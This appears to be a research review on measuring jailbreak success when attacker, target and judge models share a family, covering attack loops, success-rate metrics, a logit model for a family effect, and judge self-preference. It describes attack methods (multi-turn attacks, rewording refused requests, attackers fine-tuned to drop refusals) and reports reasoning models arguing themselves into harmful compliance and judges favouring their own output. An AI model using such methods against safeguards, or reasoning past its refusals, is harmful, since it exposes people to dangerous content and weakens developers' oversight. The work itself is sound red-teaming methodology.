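# Same-family attackers and self-jailbreaking in measurements of jailbreak robustness

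## Attackers, targets and degrees of relatedness

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to break the rules its developer trained into it, for example by writing instructions for a crime. Developers and outside researchers measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by attacking it many times and counting the successes. Writing attacks by hand is slow, so they often use a second language model, the attacker, to attack the model they are testing, the target. The attacker is often related to the target, either as the same model or as another model from the same developer. This relatedness may raise or lower the measured success rate, and researchers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

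### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus. This stage, pre-training, does not teach it which requests to decline. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, and part of that work, refusal training, teaches it to turn down harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional form as a binary decision about the request: comply fully or refuse outright. They also show that this approach can be brittle when a request is reworded. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more like a plan to do harm.

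Many jailbreaks exploit that gap between wording and content. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a transformation that starts from a base prompt, the harmful request stated plainly, and changes the text or the target's settings so that the target answers where it would otherwise have refused.

Some newer safety training focuses more on the answer than on the request. For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. Training rewards each answer with the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Two generations of one product line can therefore have learned to refuse in rather different ways. Deployed products often add filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and attackers still succeed at a high rate,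 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An attack on such a product tests the filters along with the model, and the filters may be unrelated to the attacker even when the model is related to it.

### The attack loop

The loop has three roles. The attacker receives a goal (one harmful request) and instructions for an attack method, then writes a message to the target. The target answers, and a judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, scores the answer against the goal. If the score reaches a threshold, the run counts as a success. Otherwise, the attacker reads the answer, often with the judge's feedback, and tries again if it has turns left.

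Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe most multi-turn attacks with one notation. At turn *t* the attacker updates its strategy from the history so far, then samples a new message based on the goal, the history and the strategy. The target's reply joins the history, and the judge gives a score *s*ₜ. The attack succeeds if *s*ₜ ≥ τ at some turn *t* ≤ *N*, where τ is the threshold and *N* the turn budget. The history may be one continuous conversation in which the attacker leads up to the goal gradually, several parallel conversations that share what the attacker has learned, or separate sessions that each contain only a fragment of the goal.

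An experiment can use a judge both during the attack and in the final scoring. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attacking model also gave the feedback during the attack, and a separate, neutral judge scored every answer afterwards. This separation matters when studying relatedness because the judge used during the attack can only steer it, while the final judge's scores determine the reported result.

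### Three figures from one set of runs

The term attack success rate (ASR) covers at least three quantities:

- **Per attempt:** successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- **Best of N:** the share of goals on which a given attacker succeeded at least once in N attempts.
- **Any success:** the share of goals on which at least one attempt by any attacker succeeded.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Two attackers, a copy of the target and an unrelated model, each make three attempts at each of four goals, and no run ends early.

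| Goal | Successes by the copy (of 3) | Successes by the unrelated model (of 3) | Any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| **Per attempt** | 3/12 = 25% | 2/12 = 17% | |
| **Best of three** | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% | |
| **Across both attackers** | | | 3/4 = 75% |

One could accurately report the unrelated model's success rate as 17% per attempt or 50% by best of three, and the target's vulnerability as 75%. The copy beats the unrelated model per attempt but not by best of three. A researcher looking for a family effect (the part of a pair's success that the attacker's general strength and the target's general weakness do not explain) could therefore find opposite signs in the same data, depending on the measure.

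Measured success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that when *p* = 1%, the chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts. The formula is only a guide for the loop described above, because an attacker that learns from its failures does not make independent attempts. Comparing methods that had different numbers of attempts is an easy mistake to make with any model. Chouldechova and colleagues found it in a published comparison from 2023, in which one method scored 89% against a Llama 2 model with 392 sampled answers per goal, and another scored 31% with one.

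Published figures use all these forms, and some in between. Panfilov and colleagues report the best of up to 25 attempts, as well as the highest success rate that any single attacker and method reached against each target. In the table, this maximum would be 50%, whereas pooling the successes gives 75%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives a best-of-ten figure for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the model's input. According to developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a pooled result for a browser agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent complied with 74% of harmful tasks when asked directly and with 100% once the testers combined several attacks.

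An ASR is also hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack in which the target itself rewords the request. Against Qwen3-8B, the attack's ASR on 50 goals was 100% with a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases, but 4% with one that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The stricter judge was Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the target's own family, so relatedness can also affect a measurement through the judge.

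### From the same session to an unrelated model

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built using the target itself, from transfer attacks, built on another model and then used against the target. That division is too coarse here, because "another model" can mean a close relative of the target or an unrelated model. The table shows the usual pattern for seven relations. Developers seldom publish their training data, so several entries are probable rather than confirmed. The tokenizer cuts text into the pieces a model reads and writes, so two models that share one receive a given message in exactly the same form.

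| Attacker's relation to the target | Weights | Pre-training data | Refusal data | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same session | identical, and the conversation too | identical | identical | identical |
| A fresh copy of the same weights | identical | identical | identical | identical |
| A fine-tuned copy | mostly alike, altered by later training | identical, plus additions | identical at the start; later training may undo its effect | identical |
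| Another size | usually different | largely shared | largely shared | usually shared |
| A successor | usually different | partly shared | partly shared; the method may have changed | may change |
| A model distilled from the other | usually different | that of its own base model | indirect, through the other's answers | that of its own base model |
| An unrelated model | different | overlapping public text | separate | usually different |

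The top two rows differ only in context, but context matters a good deal. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same underlying model in every role. After a failed attack, the target explained the failure in its own session, and either that session or a separate one was used to write the next attack. Refusals occurred on 13.9% of tasks with a separate session and on 47.8% with the target's own. A result from one condition therefore cannot stand in for the other, even though the weights were the same. In the strict sense, a self-attack pairs copies of a model in separate sessions.

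Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals while preserving much of its internal workings. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that had been further trained on harmless mathematics or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a set of plainly harmful requests, and the retrained ones to between 60% and 95%. Yet in s1.1-7B, the model they examined most closely, patterns of activity extracted from the original could still be used to explain and steer the retrained copy's behaviour. Because safety-trained models typically refuse to attack, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned all their attackers to remove refusals, then checked what general ability remained. An attacker fine-tuned this way and paired with its original still shares most of its weights with the target, but little of its refusal behaviour.

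Successor models vary in how much they inherit from their predecessors. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which they compare, differ in architecture, training data, overall ability and safety training. For a cleaner comparison, they also trained two models that differed only in safety method, one using refusals and the other safe-completions. They did not have these models attack each other, but a pair built this way would be close to ideal for isolating the effect of shared refusal training.

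Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student gets its tokenizer and pre-training from its base model, but its habits, perhaps including when and how it refuses, come partly from the teacher. The teacher may belong to a different developer, so a study that sorts models by brand name alone will misclassify some related pairs. Even unrelated models overlap somewhat, because their developers train on much of the same public text.

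### One model on both sides: Perez and colleagues

The practice began with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), a paper from DeepMind and New York University. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults before others do. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

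In the simplest version, the attacker was not told to be hostile and wrote half a million questions to open a conversation, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The rate rose to 7.7% when the prompt included earlier questions, weighted towards those that had worked, and to 8.7% when the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successes. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, raised the rate to 42.3% but made the questions much less varied, with 78% containing the word "invisible". Questions from paid human adversaries drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time. All of these offensive-reply rates are per attempt. In conversations of up to 16 turns, where the prompt told the attacker to provoke, offensive replies tended to become more frequent as the conversation went on.

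The prompted attackers were copies of the target's weights, and the trained ones were fine-tuned copies. The paper also includes a sibling, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, which scored 4.3% in the simplest version against the full-size model's 3.7%. When both had examples in the prompt, chosen in the same way, the sibling scored 9.8% against 7.7%. A sibling one-fortieth the size therefore did at least as well as an exact copy. This is evidence against identical weights conferring a large advantage, but it is weak because the questions were mostly innocuous and required little skill in attacking.

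One reason Perez and colleagues gave for using the target as its own attacker was that they expected "a large overlap" between the target's problems and those the attacker can find. They pointed to a case in which the attacker asked about a specific organisation whose email address the target had memorised. They also noted that an attacker's own biases limit the range of questions it generates. The study had no attacker from another family, so it could not test whether the overlap would have been smaller with one.

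The 2022 experiment also did not measure jailbreaking in today's sense, because neither the attacker nor the target had refusal training. The chatbot's polite behavior came from a prompt that described an assistant averse to offensive language and able to opt out of some questions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, describes the prompted chatbot as "still just a language model". Current models do have refusal training, and an attacker and target that share it could produce low scores for a reason the 2022 experiment could not have detected.

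### Three meanings of "self-jailbreaking"

Researchers use "self-jailbreaking" for quite different things. It can mean that one copy of a model attacks another, as in the loop above. It can also mean that the target helps prepare the attack on itself, typically by rewording a request it would have refused, as in *All in How You Ask for It* (2024). Here the term covers any method in which someone seeking a harmful answer uses a model to get it from that model or another copy of it.

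Yong and Bach use "self-jailbreaking" differently, for a failure that involves no attacker. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, receives a plainly harmful request and reasons its way into complying, for instance by assuming that the user must be a security professional. This is a fault in how the model handles ordinary requests, and it does not show how well one model attacks another.

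### Three candidate causes

If related pairs do give unusual success rates, three explanations are on offer, and they disagree about the direction.

Shared refusal training should lower the measured attack success rate. An attacker trained to decline harmful requests may refuse to write the attack or write a weak one. The run is then recorded as a failed attack, which makes the target look more robust than it is. This effect should shrink when the attacker's refusals are removed. However, an attacker that refuses regardless of its target will also do badly against models from other families, which is a general weakness and not a family effect. Refusal counts as a family effect only if it lowers success more against targets in the attacker's own family. An experiment made up only of self-attacks cannot distinguish between the two.

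Shared weaknesses should raise the attack success rate. Models that learned from the same data may have the same blind spots, so the attacker may naturally use wording that the target handles badly, even without any insight into the target. Perez and colleagues cite earlier machine learning work in which attacks transferred between models, especially when one had been trained to make predictions similar to the other's. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink gradually as the overlap in training decreases. Sibling models should have much of it and distilled models some, and an attack that works on one member of a family should transfer well to the rest.

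Self-knowledge, meaning usable information a model has about its own weak points, should also raise the attack success rate, but its effect should vary differently with relatedness. *All in How You Ask for It* argues that a model "itself knows the jailbreak prompts" because it decides from the text whether to refuse, and that it can therefore be made to produce them. This inference is shaky, because a model that reacts to a text in a certain way may not be able to predict that reaction or write a text that causes it. If the idea is right, however, the advantage should be greatest for exact copies and drop steeply once the weights differ at all, even for a sibling of equal ability.

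One cause works in the opposite direction from the other two, so a related pair could have an ordinary success rate even if the attacker has a real advantage and a real handicap of similar size. Separating these effects requires testing attackers with and without refusals against copies of themselves, sibling models and unrelated models, and adjusting statistically for each attacker's general strength and each target's general weakness.

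## Separating a family effect from attacker strength, target weakness and judge bias

A model that jailbreaks a copy of itself on 75% of goals may be a strong attacker that would jailbreak most targets, or a weak target that most attackers would jailbreak. Either could explain the 75% success rate without a family effect.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports results that could be mistaken for a family effect. In its tests of prompt injection against agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote every attack and had up to five attempts in each of 215 scenarios. Haiku succeeded in 79.5% of scenarios against itself, 32.1% against its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.4% against Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because the attacker was always the same, its strength cannot explain these differences, but the weakness of the targets can. The comparison has no second attacker to show how vulnerable Haiku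 is to attacks from other models. The choice of scenarios also favoured the self-attack, because the researchers kept only those of 1,731 candidates that had produced at least one full or partial success with Haiku while they were writing the benchmark.

### An additive model

Isolating a family effect takes at least two attackers and two targets, with each attacker tried against each target. A simple model for the results is

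logit(ASRᵢⱼ) = m + aᵢ + tⱼ + g × sᵢⱼ

ASRᵢⱼ is the success rate of attacker *i* against target *j*. It can be a rate per attempt or per goal, as long as every cell uses the same one. The logit of a rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.10 and 25% becomes −1.10. The other symbols are:

- m, the level at which an average attacker succeeds against an average target from another family;
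- aᵢ, how much stronger attacker *i* is than the average attacker;
- tⱼ, how much weaker target *j* is than the average target;
- sᵢⱼ, which is 1 if attacker and target belong to the same family and 0 if they do not;
- g, the family effect.

Raising e to the power g gives an odds ratio, the factor by which relatedness multiplies the odds of success. The logit scale accounts for the fact that success rates cannot exceed 100%, so an attacker that adds 20 percentage points against a target with a 50% success rate cannot add 20 against one at 90%.

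With two models, A and B, the model gives four equations. Adding the logits of the two self-attacks and subtracting those of the two cross-family attacks cancels m, both strengths and both weaknesses, and leaves 2g. So

g = ½ × [logit(A attacks A) + logit(B attacks B) − logit(A attacks B) − logit(B attacks A)]

Both examples below are invented. The logits stand in brackets.

| Example 1 | Target A | Target B |
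|---|---|---|
| **Attacker A** | 60% (0.41) | 40% (−0.41) |
| **Attacker B** | 70% (0.85) | 50% (0.00) |

Both attackers do 20 points better against target A than against target B, so attacker A's higher score against its own family can be explained without a family effect. Target A is weak against every attacker, and attacker B is the better attacker against every target. The formula gives g = ½ × (0.41 + 0.00 + 0.41 − 0.85), or about −0.02, which is practically zero.

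| Example 2 | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker A** | 75% (1.10) | 40% (−0.41) |
| **Attacker B** | 70% (0.85) | 65% (0.62) |

The cross-family rates are the same as in Example 1, but both self-attack success rates are 15 points higher. Now g = ½ × (1.10 + 0.62 + 0.41 − 0.85) = 0.64, an odds ratio of about 1.9, so relatedness nearly doubles the odds of success in this example. Attacker B still does worse against its own family (65%) than against A (70%), so somebody who tested only attacker B would wrongly conclude that relatedness hinders an attack.

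The same problem arises in research on language models as judges, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it distorts the results. The paper uses an additive model with an interaction term, much like the one above, for judges from four families choosing between answers from the same four families. When each judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for the others, which is the obvious statistic, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004). But this statistic mostly tracked which family wrote the better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers instead held the answers' family fixed and compared judges, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076.

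Comparing judges on the same answers was enough there because every judge gave out the same total support. Attackers aren't constrained in this way, and one can beat another against every target. Comparing attackers on the same target therefore removes the effect of target weakness but not that of attacker strength. In Example 1, the related attacker does 10 points worse than the unrelated one against target A and 10 points better against target B, even though there is no family effect.

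In a complete grid, comparing plain averages largely separates a family effect from attacker strength and target weakness. In Example 1, self-attacks and cross-family attacks both average 55%; in Example 2, they average 70% and 55%. Missing cells can make this comparison misleading. Without the cell in which A attacks B, the cross-family average in Example 1 rises to 70%, and relatedness seems to lower attack success by 15 points. Regression can still estimate g from a larger grid with a few missing cells, but not from a two-by-two grid with a missing cell.

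A two-by-two grid also cannot test the statistical model, because the model has four free quantities and fits any four cells perfectly. The single g is an average over both families, so an advantage of 0.6 in one and a handicap of 0.6 in the other would come out as zero. With one language model per family, every same-family pair is a self-attack, so the grid includes no attacks between siblings.

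If attacker strength and target weakness don't simply add, the result can also look like a family effect. A model attacking itself always faces a target of its own ability. If success is not linear in the capability gap on the logit scale, the estimate of the family effect g will include some of the curvature. Including unrelated targets that match the attacker in ability guards against this.

### Chance, shared goals and repeated runs

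To estimate how far chance alone could move g, suppose a cell's true rate is *p* and a study estimates it from *n* independent goals. The variance of the estimated logit is then roughly 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), and the standard error of g is half the square root of the sum of the four cells' variances. For Example 2 with 50 goals per cell, the variances are 0.107, 0.083, 0.095 and 0.088, and the standard error is 0.31. The 95% confidence interval for g barely excludes zero, running from about 0.04 to 1.24, or from an odds ratio of 1.04 to one of 3.4. A study of this size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.64 almost half the time.

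Example 1 is no more conclusive. Its standard error is 0.29, so a g of −0.02 is compatible with odds ratios from about 0.55 to 1.7. With 50 goals per cell, a result of "no family effect" does not rule out quite a large one. Using 200 goals per cell would halve the standard errors.

Extreme rates make the estimate of g even less precise. With 50 goals, a single cell at 98% has a variance of about 1.0, more than all four cells of Example 2 combined. Strong attackers with many attempts push best-of-N rates towards 100%, and a grid of such rates provides very little information about g.

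These calculations assume that each cell has its own independent goals. Most studies use the same goals throughout, as Nguyen and colleagues did with 50 goals for every method and target. This design is better because no cell gets an easier set of goals by chance, and a goal that is hard for everyone lowers all four rates, so its difficulty largely cancels in g. If outcomes on the same goal have correlation ρ between every pair of cells, the variance of g is multiplied by about 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error in Example 2 from 0.31 to about 0.22. The variance shrinks less, and can even grow, if some goals are especially easy for related attackers, because the two self-attack rates then rise and fall together.

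The analysis also has to account for the pairing, for example by adding a difficulty term for each goal to the model, or by resampling whole goals with all their results, as Awuni and colleagues did with their prompts. Treating 200 results on 50 shared goals as 200 independent observations gives the wrong standard error.

Shared goals do not remove chance variation within a run. The attacker and the target usually choose their words partly at random, and an early success or refusal affects what the attacker tries next. This variation can be large. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) pits an attacking program against a separate defence that screens messages on their way to a target model. It tested one combination of attacker, defence and target in three runs of 30 rounds each. The attacker succeeded in 20% of rounds in the first run, 0% in the second and 20% in the third.

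If rounds were independent and the true success rate was 13%, the average of the three runs, a 30-round run with no successes would happen about 1.4% of the time. The spread between the runs was nearly twice what independent rounds would produce. Three runs are only weak evidence that the rounds are dependent, but the arena passes hints from earlier rounds to the attacker, which would make them dependent. A run of 30 such rounds is therefore closer to one independent observation than to 30.

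Such variation is large enough to hide a family effect. The logit of 0% is minus infinity, so analysts commonly add half a success and half a failure to each cell. With that correction, moving one cell from 0 to 6 successes in 30 shifts g by about 1.4, more than twice the effect in Example 2. Measuring this variation requires repeating the whole run several times in every cell, which few studies do. Shen and colleagues repeated the runs for one of their four targets. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so they claimed no statistical significance.

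The arena also shows how much the target alone can affect the results. The same attacker and the same weak defence produced no successes in 30 rounds against one target and 21 against another. These are single runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A study that paired its self-attack with the second target and its cross-family attack with the first would report this difference between targets as a large family effect.

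### Judges that favour their relatives

The judge can also come from the target's family, the attacker's or both. Outside jailbreaking, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that language models favour their own output when judging, and that this preference was related to their ability to recognise their own text. The models tested are now several generations old, but the finding has held up in newer ones.

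*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. Self-preference was measured as the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank its own writer gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing better answers does not in itself raise a model's self-preference score. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. Telling the judges who had written each answer weakened the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions.

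Judges can still favor their own answers when the task is stricter. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 judges decided whether answers met yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. The study compared how often each judge passed a criterion that an answer had failed, for its own answers and for those from other families. On a coding benchmark, most judges made this error more often for their own answers. GPT-5 did so 20 times as often, but such mistakes were rare, as it judged 97% of all criteria correctly. On an instruction-following test, the bias was mild, and it was statistically clear for only two judges.

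Some evidence suggests that judges can show little self-preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each graded their own and the other's answers against a fixed rubric, and all four average scores fell between 0.861 and 0.886. Applying the contrast used for g to the raw scores gives about 0.005 points against self-preference, which is effectively zero, although with one model per family the result may not carry over to others. Self-preference seems strongest when a judge ranks answers against each other and weaker when it scores each answer separately, as jailbreak judges usually do. Pombal and colleagues found the same difference within a single study.

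Judges also favor other models from their own family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own answers. Over 9,312 judgments, judges from all four families still gave other models in their family extra support, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The models were open-weight ones from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Adding this predictability to the statistical model cut the family coefficient by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the preference, although the researchers rightly don't call it the cause.

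Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models by similarity instead of by family, measuring how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong answers. High accuracy alone makes models agree: two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that was possible beyond it:

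κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without showing them the solutions. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because capable models resemble capable judges and also answer better. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

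The models in this study are from 2024, but its finding that different models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable matters for any later choice of judge. A judge from another developer may share many of the target's blind spots, so a small family effect in judging could mean that all the judges make the same mistakes.

### Judges of jailbreaks

It is still unclear how a judge treats harmful answers from a model in its own family. Judging harm differs from judging quality, and the results of the few direct checks from 2026 do not match the research on quality.

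Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 attempts in which Haiku had been attacker, target and judge. The two judges agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had not, and in the other 3 the reverse was true, so the success rate would have been about 4.5 points higher on GPT-5.4's verdicts. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that Haiku's judging did not inflate their figures, which seems fair for this sample. But the check had only one target, so it cannot show whether Haiku is lenient toward its own family, Haiku is lenient toward all models, or GPT-5.4 is strict. Separating these explanations would require repeating the check on another family's answers.

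Two studies of other harms looked for a family pattern and found little. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that individual judges gave to each model. It found no strong tendency for judges to record fewer failures for their own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-judge simulated counselling that GPT-4o-mini had already judged for harm. The two judges agreed on 60% of turns by GPT-3.5 and 62% of turns by Gemini 2.5. These similar rates are weaker evidence against family bias than they seem, because they don't show which judge was more lenient. If each judge were lenient towards its own family, agreement would fall by a similar amount in both cases.

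A larger worry is whether automated judges recognise successful jailbreaks at all. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attack methods and four targets. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the combination of attack and target. On plain harmful requests, a classifier built on Llama 2 correctly judged 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a model in the same family, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

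*RedDarwin* (2026) reports much better results for its judge, a DeepSeek model. On 100 answers, it matched one human's verdicts 95% of the time and another's 96%. This is compatible with the result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* because the samples differ, and a judge can be right about nearly all answers while still being close to guessing on the ones that decide a comparison. *RedDarwin* sampled from its experimental results in general, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* had humans label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes the easy refusals.

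Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are accurate. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), every automated judge reported more successes than human raters did, by 25 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the judges largely agreed with one another. That check used only 20 answers. In the coin-flip study, which was larger, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong on several kinds of request.

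### Which way a related judge pushes the result

A judge from the target's family could record too many successful jailbreaks or too few. Common jailbreak rubrics score how specific and convincing an answer is, so a judge that overrates its own family's prose will record too many. If the judge is instead asked whether an answer is acceptable, the same bias will produce too few. Shared training could also lower the count, because a judge trained on the same idea of harm as the target may overlook the harmful content that the target failed to recognise when it answered. The Haiku check points towards missed harm and the quality research towards excess credit, so a researcher cannot assume the direction of the error in advance.

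Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that turns such errors into a measured success rate:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge records as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it records as successes. In the paper's example, two targets both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge records 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first target, and 90% and 30% on the second.

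This kind of error distorts g only if it differs between same-family and cross-family pairs. The table shows the results of applying several invented judges to the rates in Example 1, where the true family effect is about zero.

| Judge | A attacks A | A attacks B | B attacks A | B attacks B | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 60% | 40% | 70% | 50% | −0.02 |
| One judge from A's family throughout; misses a fifth of the successes in A's answers | 48% | 40% | 56% | 50% | 0.04 |
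| The attacker judges; misses a fifth of the successes in its own family's answers | 48% | 40% | 70% | 40% | −0.46 |
| The attacker judges; counts a fifth of its own family's failures as successes | 68% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 0.36 |

A single judge related to target A makes A look 12 to 14 points safer than it is, whichever model attacks. The statistical model attributes nearly all of this error to A's target weakness, so g hardly changes. When the attacker judges its own work, the judge is related to the target in the self-attacks but not in the others. The error is then confounded with the family effect, and it can produce an odds ratio of 0.63 or 1.43 when no family effect exists. This is a realistic danger because using one model in every role is convenient and common.

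The easiest control is therefore to use the same final judge in every cell. A judge from a family that supplies neither attackers nor targets is better still, because it also keeps same-family bias out of the individual rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a fixed panel of five judges from five developers, none of them Anthropic, and counted a success only if at least four agreed. It argues that any panel error shifts the rates for all targets equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. As the formula above shows, that holds only if the panel is equally accurate on every target.

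Panels and strict thresholds reduce false successes, but a panel cannot correct an error that all its members share. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), requiring three judges to agree lowered the reported success of multi-turn attacks, and the drop was largest for methods whose own judges had been lenient. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

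Using the same neutral judge to score every final answer doesn't correct for bias during the conversation. If the attacker scores its own progress, it can mistake a weak answer for a success and end the run early, when a few more turns might have produced a real jailbreak. The neutral judge then scores only the weak answer. If attackers are more lenient towards targets from their own family, this would lower the measured jailbreak rate for same-family pairs. Every attacker-target pair should therefore also use the same judge during the conversation, or every run should use its full number of turns.

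Researchers who have saved the targets' answers can test for judge bias directly, without running new attacks. They can have judges from each family score the same answers and check whether related judges score them differently from unrelated ones, as Ansari and colleagues did for medical answers. This would also show how much the conclusions depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight automated judges on identical outputs, and in one comparison the choice of judge and threshold changed which model looked more robust.

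Human labels are the most thorough remedy, provided they cover every combination of attacker and target, because the judge's accuracy can vary between combinations. With estimates of both error rates, the true success rate can be calculated from the measured one: α = (measured ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). For the two targets that measured as 46% and 60%, this gives 50% for each. The correction also adds noise, since dividing by 0.6 increases the sampling error by two thirds. The labels must include answers that the judge recorded as failures. Many audits check only the recorded successes to save effort, which would have missed the 11 cases of harm that Haiku failed to detect in its own answers.

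Some attack goals avoid judge bias because success can be checked directly. Shen and colleagues planted invented account numbers and codes in the target's documents, so they could identify a leak by checking whether the target had reproduced one of them. This works for secrets and for actions that leave a trace, such as an email sent to the wrong address, but not for most of the harmful requests in jailbreak benchmarks, where a judge still has to decide whether the answer would help.

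## What attacker-by-target comparisons show

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 ran several attackers against several targets. Researchers need at least this design to distinguish a family effect from a strong attacker or a weak target. The studies cover 16, more than 600 and 36 attacker-target pairs. Only the smallest was designed to test whether a model is more effective at attacking models from its own family.

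### Sixteen pairs of 2023 models

In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (NAACL 2025, industry track), Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM Research used four models as both attackers and targets: Meta's Llama 2 in two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. They tested every combination of attacker and target, including the two Llamas attacking each other. All four models came out in 2023, so the scores don't show how robust current models are.

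The attackers kept their refusal training. Each worked on 100 harmful questions, chosen to represent a larger set, and had five turns per question. It could open the conversation in any way, so it did not have to reveal its aim. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored every answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and each conversation's score was that of its most harmful answer. The table gives the averages over the 100 questions, with self-attacks in bold.

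| Attacker | Llama 13B as target | Llama 70B as target | GPT-3.5 as target | Mixtral as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | **1.26** | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Llama 70B | 1.29 | **1.46** | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.28 | **1.59** | 1.92 |
| Mixtral | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | **2.64** |

Kour and colleagues ranked the attackers on each target, and Mixtral came first every time. Against Llama 70B and GPT-3.5, a copy of the target came second, and against Llama 13B, the larger Llama model did. The researchers concluded they had too little evidence to say that models attack their own type more successfully.

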